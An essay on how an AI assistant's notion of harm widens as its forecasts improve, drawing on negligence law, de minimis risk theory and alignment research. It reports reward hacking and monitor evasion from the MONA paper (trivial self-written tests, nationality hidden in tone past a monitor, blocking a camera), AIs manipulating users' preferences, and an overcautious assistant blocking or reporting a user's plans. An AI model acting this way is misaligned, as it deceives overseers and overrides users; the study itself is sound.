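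Some frozen rewards stay reliable during training. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen model that scored solutions to maths problems ranked right answers above wrong ones as well after 310 training steps as at the start. Using its exact scores as the reward, though, produced gains that later shrank as the trained model exploited a length bias. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that a frozen reward model was enough where it already captured the true goal, and otherwise led to reward hacking, in which an AI collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. Developers can check a maths reward against right answers, but they can't easily check whether a standard has captured everything people mean by harm.

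### People whose standards change

A standard frozen at a date also assumes that people had settled judgements on that date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over several sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. For the least consistent group, models trained on one session usually predicted answers less accurately in later sessions.

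Some of these changes may have come from tiredness and others from careful thought, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Averaging over many people removes much of the random variation, but that doesn't help an assistant that has learned one user's standard. Two weeks is also too short to show how her values might change over a decade.

The assistant may also be one of the causes of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions to cover this. The usual model has states of the world s, actions a, probabilities for the next state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's action can affect the next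 θ as well as the next state. The designer must then decide whose evaluation counts. Two natural choices for the total to maximise are

- initial preferences: the sum over time of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1});
- current preferences: the sum over time of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate being shown them at −100, but once converted, he rates each further showing at +100. An AI that follows his current preferences accepts the loss at the first step because its total score is positive by the third. Similarly, if a welfare assistant's user rates loneliness as a serious harm, the assistant could lower the harm it measures by persuading her that she prefers to be alone.

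Holding the initial preferences fixed prevents that trick but causes lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories, and if he begins to doubt them, it will try to make him believe them again. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet although the life would make him miserable. An AI that follows his first preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. Periodically retraining the AI on his new preferences may not help, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state of mind may sincerely ask to stay in it.

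An assistant that plans further ahead has more ways to change its user and more time to benefit from the change. It can also predict bad effects that a short-sighted system misses, such as clickbait gradually reducing a reader's trust, so limiting how far it plans is only a partial remedy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious. One evaluates events by the preferences the person would have had without the AI, which requires another forecast that nobody can check. The strictest accepts a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, whichever preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory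 of whose preferences count.

### Whether fixing the words fixes what they cover

Lawyers have long had a version of this dispute over the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791 and forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Originalists think that the original meaning of these words should bind judges now, while living constitutionalists think that constitutional law should develop as circumstances and values change. In *The Fixation Thesis*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum argues that a text's meaning is fixed when it is written. For example, someone who ignored when and where an old letter was written would misunderstand it. He suggests that living constitutionalists may also accept that meaning is fixed, and disagree with originalists about how the text applies today.

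The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between a concept, such as cruelty, and a conception of it, a particular view of what is cruel. Marmor writes in *Meaning and Belief in Constitutional Interpretation* that people who favour a contemporary reading typically hold that the Constitution entrenches only the concept. The standard test is the death penalty. The Fifth Amendment allows the state to take a life after due process, so its framers evidently didn't think all executions were cruel. *Inferring and Explaining* suggests that Justice Harry Blackmun, who came to reject the death penalty, could answer this point with Dworkin's distinction. The framers would then have bound later judges to avoid cruelty, but not to share their view of which punishments are cruel.

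Dworkin accepted that interpretation should begin with what the words originally meant, as The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* explains, yet he wanted judges to make ambitious moral claims. His opponent was Justice Antonin Scalia. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) sets out the possible readings, which one can apply to an assistant told in 2026 to prevent "serious harm to health":

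- The instruction covers what its authors expected it to cover, such as overdoses and falls. This is expectation originalism, and the assistant helps with the restaurant.
- It covers the specific outcomes that people in 2026 considered serious. The assistant objects once it foresees heart disease, but it ignores a disease discovered in 2030.
- It covers whatever fits the general principle that people held in 2026. The assistant counts the new disease as well. Scalia described his own reading of the Constitution in this way, as dated but abstract.
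- It covers whatever really is serious harm, on the best view available when the assistant applies it. This is closest to Dworkin's reading, and it could come to include lasting stress.

Only the first reading protects the restaurant from better forecasts, and it does so by ignoring a danger that the instruction's writers would have recognised if anyone had told them. The second and third exclude new opinions about harm but allow new facts. What the instruction covers can therefore change even when its wording is fixed, and the instruction doesn't indicate which reading to use. A court that changes its reading has to publish its reasons, which people can criticise, but a language model's reading may change in an upgrade without anyone noticing.

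### A standard frozen in 1950

If developers had frozen a harm standard in 1950, it would have kept that period's blind spots. Lead paint and passive smoking are weak examples, because new forecasts alone would have been enough to classify both as harmful under the frozen standard.

But better forecasts can't correct a mistake about which outcomes are bad. The first edition of the DSM, the psychiatric handbook, classed homosexuality as a disorder in 1952, and psychiatrists didn't remove it until 1973. An assistant with a standard of harm from that period might have tried to prevent a man from falling in love with another man, and it would have interfered more often as it got better at predicting whom people would love.

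Language models trained on old text give some idea of what such a standard might contain. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a phrase of the time, "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral opening, wrote an ordinary birth notice. These are single samples, but they show that a prompt can elicit the period's prejudice.

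People may also be too generous to the past when they choose a date. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess how a language model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her, which pollsters had asked about in 1936. For about half of them, the model had learned only from text published before 1930. Their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with a drop from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to a modern model. Surviving print is only a partial record of a period, so the old model's answers don't establish what people believed in 1930.

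Continual updating can cause lock-in as well. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs and gives each a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂. Users take the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. If

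(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics they tried, the group converged on an extreme view. They then looked for signs of this in WildChat, which contains more than 800,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of three switches to a new model version. But variety rose over the whole period among users of GPT-3.5, and when they followed individual heavy users, the effect on the main measure was just short of statistical significance. They call the evidence early because something else might have changed on the same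 dates.

If a similar loop affects judgements of harm, freezing the standard has the advantage of breaking it. A frozen standard does not learn from its users, so λ₁ is zero. Users may still pick up the standard's mistakes, but their agreement won't increase its confidence in them.

### Dated versions

A developer can try to avoid both kinds of lock-in by issuing the standard in dated versions. For example, the assistant uses the 2026 version until an authorised group of people has compared it with the next version on a fixed set of cases and approved the replacement. New versions can correct blind spots, and the standard doesn't change between releases.

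Several technical remedies keep an ageing standard current by updating it automatically. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that steadily gives old preference data less weight, and reports that it copes with changing preferences where a standard training method gets worse. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring a person's present preferences from their recent choices and how long each choice took. Both methods let the standard change without anyone deciding that it should, which is harm-concept drift.

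The security company Sangfor already updates a harm classifier in versions, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of revision. When the classifier missed a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, staff confirmed the gap, and an automated system wrote training examples, retrained the classifier and released it. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas amending a list can take months. The classifier kept its general competence. But people approved only the topic, and the automated system determined which gambling questions counted as harmful. For a welfare assistant, someone should also approve the finished version.

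The developer needs to do more than pick the standard with the best score in the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how repeatedly accepting the candidate with the best test result can make a system worse even though each change is recorded as a gain. Suppose the current standard agrees with a human panel on 90 percent of all cases, and each of ten retrained candidates agrees on 89 percent. On a test of 200 cases, the best candidate will typically score about 92 percent by luck (if the candidates' errors are independent). The developer would then replace a better standard with a worse one and record an improvement. Testing the winner again on new cases would usually expose the mistake.

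Fixed cases also go out of date. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examined a benchmark for searching software documentation a year after its first snapshot. One project had shrunk from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and it supplied 25 percent of the documents that supported the answers, down from 51 percent. A set of harm cases from 2026 would likewise miss concerns that arise by 2036. The developer can keep the old cases for comparison and add a new, dated group with each version.

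Comparing how two versions score the same outcomes shows whether the standard has changed, but not whether the assistant's behaviour has. The developer should therefore also rerun whole plans after every forecast upgrade, even if the standard is the same. If the new forecasts add 40 objections, as in the invented rerun, the group could accept them, raise the threshold or delay the upgrade. In each case the group would have made a decision about the wider scope, so it would no longer be drift.

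This depends on who is in the group. After ten years with the assistant, its users may have come to share its view of what is dangerous and might approve a version that people without an assistant would reject. Carroll and colleagues' work suggests including some people who have never used one, for as long as the developer can find them.

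## Cutting off distant and unlikely harms

A developer who doesn't want to review dozens of new objections after every upgrade could let the assistant forecast as far as it can, but have it ignore harms that are too distant, too unlikely or too indirect when it decides whether to object. This rule is a foreseeability cutoff. Unlike frozen forecasts, it lets the assistant respond to new dangers that are close or likely enough.

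### Time, probability and causal distance

Foreseen harm is a sum over the possible outcomes, and a cutoff removes or shrinks some of its terms:

- With a horizon of T years, the assistant counts an outcome only if it would happen within T years. With a yearly discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it multiplies the harm of an outcome in year t by γᵗ.
- With a minimum probability p, it counts an outcome only if the chance of that outcome is at least p.
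- With a limit of k on causal distance, it counts an outcome only if the chain of causes leading to it from the action has at most k links.

A horizon matters most for small, steady risks. If a job carries a 0.1 percent risk of a crippling injury each year, the chance of an injury is 0.5 percent over 5 years and 4.9 percent over 50. An assistant that objects once the risk reaches 1 percent would help the user take the job if it looked 5 years ahead, but would object if it looked 50 years ahead.

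A discount factor gradually reduces the weight given to later harms. With a factor of 0.9 a year, an injury in year 30 keeps 4 percent of its weight, and all future years together count for as much as nine undiscounted ones. The weight never reaches zero, so a grave enough harm still matters. A harm of 1,000 in year 30 counts as 42, whereas a 20-year horizon would exclude it.

Discounting distant harms is hard to justify, since the choir singer's back pain won't hurt any less for being fifteen years away. Calibrated probabilities already account for distant forecasts being less reliable. If a developer still uses the discount to express distrust of those forecasts, they should move the discount factor towards 1 as the forecasts improve, which would make the distant harms count again.

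A minimum probability excludes unlikely outcomes individually, even when their combined probability is above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1 in 10,000 and a plan has a thousand independent risks of 1 in 100,000 each. Each risk falls below the minimum, so the foreseen harm is zero, but the chance that at least one happens is about 1 percent.

In the restaurant case, heart disease is four links away from the user's decision, through lost income, stress and bad sleep. A limit of three links would remove it. But the chain would have five links if a more detailed model put high blood pressure between bad sleep and heart disease, and only one if a statistical model connected career changes directly to heart disease. The developer would have to keep the map of causes fixed as well as the limit.

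The table applies each cutoff to the restaurant. It also includes the leaking boiler, which has a 30 percent chance of killing her in the first year. (The threshold for objecting is still 0.1, death and heart disease both count as 20, and the numbers are invented.)

| Cutoff | Heart disease, strong forecast | Heart disease, effects in both directions | Leaking boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 |
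| Five-year horizon | 0.04 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 a year | 0.08 | 0.13 | 5.4 |
| Minimum probability of 2% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| At most three causal links | 0 | 0 | 6 |

(A fifth of the heart disease appears in the first five years and the rest evenly over the next ten.)

Unlike the list of forbidden acts, every cutoff here lets the assistant warn her about the boiler. But with the discount factor, the assistant helps under the strong forecast and then objects after the next upgrade, so discounting only delays the widening.

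The scope can also widen under the other cutoffs, even when they stay fixed. An assistant with a five-year horizon can still discover new kinds of harm that occur within five years. A minimum probability, like the threshold for objecting, can include more cases when better information distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones. If the average risk of heart disease from changing careers is 1.5 percent, a minimum of 2 percent excludes that risk for everyone. If a blood test then shows that a tenth of users have a 10.5 percent risk, the minimum no longer excludes it for them.

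### How courts draw the line

Judges face a similar problem in negligence cases, where they decide whether someone who failed to take reasonable care must pay for the damage. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), heard by the Court of Appeals of New York, two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged a small parcel of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded and knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured Mrs Palsgraf.

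She lost by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that a person is negligent only towards people he could have foreseen endangering. Nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to a woman standing far away, so the guards had not wronged her, even if they had been careless with the parcel itself.

Judge Andrews, who dissented, preferred a limit on causal distance. He thought a careless person wrongs anyone he injures, foreseeably or not, but owes damages only if the injury is close enough to the act. Among other things, he would consider how many other causes came between the act and the injury, and how remote the injury was in time and space. Mrs Palsgraf was perhaps 25 or 30 feet away and the explosion was immediate, so he would have upheld her award.

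Andrews admitted that the limit on liability was arbitrary. "This is not logic," he wrote. "It is practical politics." For example, if a railroad negligently set fire to a man's haystack, and sparks from it burned his house and his neighbour's, New York courts compensated him but not the neighbour.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by a federal appeals court, has no cutoff. In January 1944 a barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the attendant had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In his formula,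 someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L its gravity.

Under this formula, even a tiny probability counts if the injury is grave or the precaution is a small burden. The assistant's rule has no equivalent of B, because it compares foreseen harm with a fixed threshold however much avoiding the harm would burden the user. For heart disease on the strong forecast, P × L is 0.2. Giving up a restaurant she would enjoy might lower her wellbeing by several points, so the formula doesn't require it. A yearly check-up that halved the risk would be worth 0.1 and might lower her wellbeing by 0.01, so the assistant should suggest one. Hand also recognised that precautions can take over a person's life, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the attendant must go ashore at times.

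English judges came closer to setting a minimum probability of harm in the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). In August 1947 a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground, and it struck Miss Stone on the road outside her house, almost 100 yards away. About six balls had reached the road in 38 years. The Lords decided that the club had not been negligent, and Lord Porter wrote that "the existence of some risk is an ordinary incident of life".

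Lord Reid agreed that the club could have foreseen such an injury, but he didn't think this was enough to make it liable. He said a careful person tries not to create a risk that is "substantial", in a passage the High Court later quoted in another cricket case, *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020). He thought the case was near the borderline, and he would have decided for Miss Stone if the risk had been anything more than extremely small.

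Two cases arose from one fire in Sydney. The crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into the harbour, where it later caught fire. In the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), a dock company sought compensation for the fire damage. Under an English precedent from 1921, a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence. In the 1921 case, stevedores had knocked a board into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The company responsible for the stevedores had to pay, although nobody could have expected a spark.

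The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, rejected the precedent. It held that people are responsible only for the kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The trial judge had found that the defendants couldn't reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so they were not liable in negligence for the fire.

The owners of two ships damaged in the fire brought their own case, which the Privy Council decided in 1966 (reported in 1967). The trial judge had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought it very hard, but not impossible, to set the oil alight on water. The Privy Council held that a reasonable chief engineer would have known there was a real risk of fire. He should have prevented the spill even though a fire was unlikely, because a fire could do so much damage and there was no good reason to let the oil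 escape. People may ignore a small risk only if they have a reason to, such as the high expense of removing it.

The two judges disagreed about whether the same fire was foreseeable because they heard different evidence about what people knew. An assistant with better forecasts changes that kind of evidence in much the same way.

### Whose foresight sets the limit

A developer who tells an assistant to ignore unforeseeable harms has to say who must be unable to foresee them. A cutoff based on what the assistant can foresee removes almost nothing, since the assistant can't forecast the excluded harms anyway, and it moves outward with every upgrade. A cutoff based on what an ordinary person can foresee stays nearly fixed. Most people can see that opening a restaurant may leave the owner short of money and sleep, but few would connect her heart disease to the change of job.

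The choice of whose foresight sets the cutoff can greatly affect how many plans the assistant flags. Suppose each kind of harm independently affects 1 percent of plans, as in the earlier calculation, and the assistant correctly flags every plan that will cause a harm it counts. If successive versions foresee 10, 40 and 200 kinds of harm, the share of plans flagged grows from 10 to 33 to 87 percent under a cutoff based on the assistant's own foresight. If ordinary people can foresee 8 of these kinds, a cutoff based on their foresight keeps the share at 8 percent for all three versions.

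The ordinary person's limit moves a little as people learn. Parents today can foresee damage from lead paint that parents in 1950 couldn't have. The assistant may speed this up, since what it tells millions of users about restaurants and heart disease will eventually become common knowledge. A developer could find the limit by showing plans to people who haven't seen the forecasts, asking them what might go wrong, and counting the harms that, say, a tenth of them mention.

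The second *Wagon Mound* case suggests a limit in between. The Privy Council asked what a chief engineer should have known, which is more than most passengers would have known. A court or regulator could ask what a competent assistant of the same type would foresee. That limit would widen as the whole industry improved, but a single company's upgrade would hardly affect it.

An ordinary-person cutoff, which makes an AI ignore any harm an ordinary person would miss, can be fatal when only the AI can see a grave harm. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so the restaurant's owner can't detect the leak. Under this cutoff, an assistant that has read the inspection report will still help her move in without mentioning the 30 percent chance of death.

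Courts don't excuse people in that position. In the first *Wagon Mound* case, the Privy Council said it would be wrong for someone to escape liability for indirect damage "if he foresaw or could reasonably foresee the intervening events". It also discussed an 1872 case in which a servant washed a van in the street. The water ran down to a grating blocked by ice and froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke its leg. The servant's employer didn't have to pay because there was no evidence that he knew about the grating, but the judge said that knowing about it could have made him liable. Cardozo's reasoning also depended on what the guards could tell about the parcel, so Mrs Palsgraf would have had a much better claim if they had seen an X-ray of it.

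Judges use the reasonable person standard mainly because it would be unfair to hold people liable for harms they couldn't have known about. That doesn't justify an assistant keeping quiet about a harm it does know about. A better argument for counting only harms an ordinary person could foresee is that nobody else can check a harm only the AI can see. Suppose an assistant predicts hidden deadly dangers in 50 of 1,000 plans and is right about 5, each of which would kill one person. If it ignores all 50, five people die. If it acts on all 50, it raises 45 false alarms. If each alarm leads only to an inspection, saving five lives is well worth the 45 unnecessary inspections. But if the assistant responds to each alarm by stopping someone from signing a restaurant lease, the users who lose their restaurants for no reason have a serious complaint.

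A developer could therefore keep the ordinary-person limit for most harms and make an exception for grave ones that someone can verify. The boiler meets both conditions, but a 1 percent rise in the risk of heart disease meets neither very well, because no one can check now how the owner's health will change over the next fifteen years.

Recent legal work on AI asks who can foresee what an AI will do, rather than what the AI itself can foresee. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people can't be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in ways they have no intuition for. Developers could foresee much more of it if they spent time and money on testing, but they currently have the least incentive to do so. In a recent lawsuit over its Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened, but the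 jury was not persuaded.

Rane proposes that responsibility should depend on how each party behaved given what they knew about the system, and that regulators should require tests before release and publication of the results. If the developer of a welfare assistant were liable only for harms the assistant actually predicted, it would have a reason to keep the forecasts poor. A duty to carry out reasonable tests reduces that incentive. Under such a duty, "could reasonably foresee" must cover what the developer would have found if it had looked.

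### Dividing up the risks

Regulators call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to ignore, and most people ignore such risks every day. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of driving to get a missing dinner ingredient and disregarding the chance of a fatal car accident. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that rational decision-making cannot include a rule of ignoring risks below a cutoff, whether the cutoff applies to probability alone or to probability multiplied by severity.

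One difficulty is where to put the cutoff. Martin Peterson objects by asking why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one very slightly higher. Some people would instead ignore risks whose effects nobody can detect. Sven Ove Hansson replies by comparing substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. If the original risk was near zero, investigators can identify the victims. If it was 10 percent, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, even though the substance kills just as many people.

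Peterson favours a vague limit and says that nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that whether such a risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, it would kill about 100 million people.

Their main objection is that the result depends on how people divide up the risks. In the cricket case, suppose one in a hundred balls that reach the road hits somebody. Miss Stone's club would then injure a passer-by about once in 630 years, which it might reasonably ignore. A thousand similar clubs would injure about 16 people every ten years. If each club decides for itself, all of them may ignore the risk, but a national cricket board that looked at the total could not.

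Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a rule for ignoring small risks would have to apply to the whole population over time. A regulator deciding about one new chemical would then have to predict the combined long-term effects of that chemical and every other one that companies might introduce later. Nobody can do this, so the rule loses its main advantage, which was to save people from having to think about small risks.

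An AI can divide risks much more finely than a regulator. A 1 percent chance of heart disease over fifteen years comes to about 1 in 550,000 for each day. If an upgraded assistant predicts the day on which a user will fall ill, and ignores any day whose probability is below a higher minimum than that, it will ignore her heart disease altogether. More detailed forecasts would then narrow the scope of harm, even though her overall risk was the same.

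There is a further objection to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose a committee must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk falls below the cutoff, the committee must treat the paints as equally good, although the safer paint is at least as good in every situation and better in some.

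An assistant can meet that objection by using the cutoff to decide whether to object to a plan, while still preferring the safer paint when it chooses between two. The problem of division is harder to solve. A developer can reduce it by grouping outcomes in advance, for example by applying the minimum to death from any cause within ten years. The assistant could also keep a running total for each user, so that a thousand small risks would eventually count. But the developer also has to consider the total across all users. If 100 million people use the assistant and it ignores a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for each of them, it may be ignoring 1,000 deaths a year.

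Others, such as Aven and Seif, defend the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk ...". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* People have limited time, and a rough rule may lead to much the same decisions as a full analysis. This defence gets weaker as AI improves, since a machine can consider one more outcome with little extra computation. But the user's attention is still limited, and she won't read a list of thousands of remote dangers before she signs a lease.

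I find the most persuasive reply in what happens without any cutoff.

Suppose a forecaster gives a one in a billion chance that the restaurant's kitchen will start a pandemic, and scores the harm of a pandemic at a billion. The foreseen harm is 1, ten times the threshold, so the assistant objects to the restaurant because of an event no one has evidence for. No track record could show whether the true chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

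The St. Petersburg game is an older version of this problem. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If we ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth $13. Lundgren and Stefánsson set such arguments aside, partly because infinite sequences have little practical relevance. But the pandemic example needs only one very large number, which an assistant will find if it imagines enough disasters.

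Smith proposes a cutoff based on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. This helps with the problem of division, because a group of events is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member. A certain death therefore can't be split into parts that are all abnormal enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, give three arguments against the proposal, mainly against its reliance on a cutoff. The proposal would also be little help to the restaurant's owner, because heart disease after years of stress and bad sleep is not abnormal.

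A minimum probability is easiest to defend as a limit on which forecasts to trust. A developer could set it at the lowest level where someone can check the assistant's calibration, apply it to broad groups of outcomes, and lower it as evidence improves. The scope of harm might then widen again, but only to include risks for which someone had tested the assistant's forecasts.

### A horizon built into training

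Besides limiting which harms the assistant counts, a developer can limit how far ahead training rewards an AI for planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, does this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, such as tampering with a test now to get a better score later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions that maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. With MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training considers only the reward for the current step, which is

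r = rᴵ + rᴬ.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can therefore learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

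In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

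The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. With a horizon of one step and good guidance from the overseer, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With noisier guidance, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so safety and performance can trade off.

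Farquhar and colleagues also tested horizons between one step and the whole task. Such a horizon gives full credit for rewards within a set number of steps and none for later ones, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the credit as rewards get further away. These experiments are small, with two steps in the language-model settings. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may not be able to understand, and they don't recommend it for current ones.

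Ordinary training might reward a welfare assistant for gradually talking a lonely user into preferring to be alone. MONA would remove that incentive because later rewards couldn't reinforce the first steps of the plan. The overseer would also have to approve of each step on its own merits.

But MONA doesn't limit how far ahead the assistant can forecast or which harms it counts. If the overseer thinks heart risks fifteen years away justify objecting to a restaurant, training will reward the assistant for objecting. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, so the overseer's foresight may also grow with every upgrade. If the developer wants the assistant to disregard the distant or unlikely harms that an ordinary person would, it has to choose overseers who disregard them too.

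MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that returned the expected answer to each test. An assistant still has an incentive to influence the overseer who scores the current step, so it could tell them a frightening story about the restaurant to win approval for objecting to it. Some single steps also have large consequences. An assistant can cancel a lease with one email, and the consequences for the user last just as long if the assistant was trained with a short horizon.

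Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes in the loan setting. They let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scored its decision, and the hidden signals about nationality came back. A developer who scored each new step using the real results of past plans could lose the protection in the same way. This risk makes it harder to correct an overseer who is wrong about restaurants, because the most obvious correction is to show the overseer what happened to people who opened them.

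## Limiting what the AI may do about a harm it foresees

Lists, frozen definitions and cutoffs can each make an assistant disregard a danger it has correctly foreseen. A developer could instead let the assistant count every harm it foresees but limit what it may do in response. For example, the user who wants to open a restaurant might not mind an assistant that predicts heart disease, as long as it can't cancel her lease.

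### Six responses and their thresholds

An assistant can respond to a foreseen harm in at least six ways, given here roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

- record the forecast without telling anyone;
- tell the user;
- ask her to confirm the plan before it continues;
- decline to help, which leaves her free to go ahead without it;
- block the plan, for example by freezing a payment;
- report the plan to someone else, such as a building inspector or the police.

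A single threshold for all six would make little sense, since a mistaken warning wastes a minute and a mistaken police report can put someone in a cell. Judge Learned Hand's comparison of a precaution's burden with the harm it prevents suggests a way to set them separately. Let c be the burden a response puts on people, e the share of the foreseen harm it would prevent, and H the foreseen harm. The response is worth making when e × H is at least c, so its threshold is

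t = c / e.

The table gives invented values, on the same scale as before.

| Response | Burden (c) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Threshold (c / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Ask her to confirm | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Decline to help | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Block the plan | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| Report it to others | 18 | 90% | 20 |

Recording a foreseen harm doesn't prevent it by itself, so the formula gives no threshold for recording, but the record lets people check the forecasts later. The burden of blocking includes the loss of the user's own choice. Forecasts can't be used to measure what that choice is worth, so the developer has to decide.

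In the restaurant case, the foreseen harm from heart disease was 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the forecast, so the assistant tells the user about it and then helps her sign the lease. The leaking boiler scores 6, so the assistant may decline to arrange the opening. It should warn her first, because most people would repair the boiler once they knew. If she refuses to repair it, and four cooks will work beside it, each with the same 30 percent chance of dying, the foreseen harm to them is 24. The assistant may then call an inspector.

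Separate thresholds for warning and blocking also limit what an upgrade can do. As worked out earlier, the share of plans that can reach a threshold is at most the average foreseen harm divided by that threshold. An assistant with an average of 0.05 can therefore warn about at most half of all plans and block at most 1 in 200. If an upgrade doubles the average, the assistant might warn about every plan, but it could still block at most 1 in 100. Most of the widening would be extra warnings, provided the forecasts aren't badly inflated and nobody lowers the thresholds.

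### Constraints and goals

A threshold lets an assistant block an action whenever the harm it forecasts is large enough. An assistant that imagines a pandemic starting in the restaurant's kitchen could justify blocking the lease on a one in a billion chance. A developer could prevent this by forbidding the assistant to block anything, whatever it forecasts.

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished side constraints from goals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do, for example by forbidding it to violate anyone's rights. A goal is an outcome the agent should bring about, such as the fewest possible violations, whoever commits them. In Nozick's example, a mob will burn and kill unless someone punishes an innocent person for the crime that enraged it. An agent whose goal is to minimise violations should punish that person, but an agent under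 the constraint must not, even though more people will suffer.

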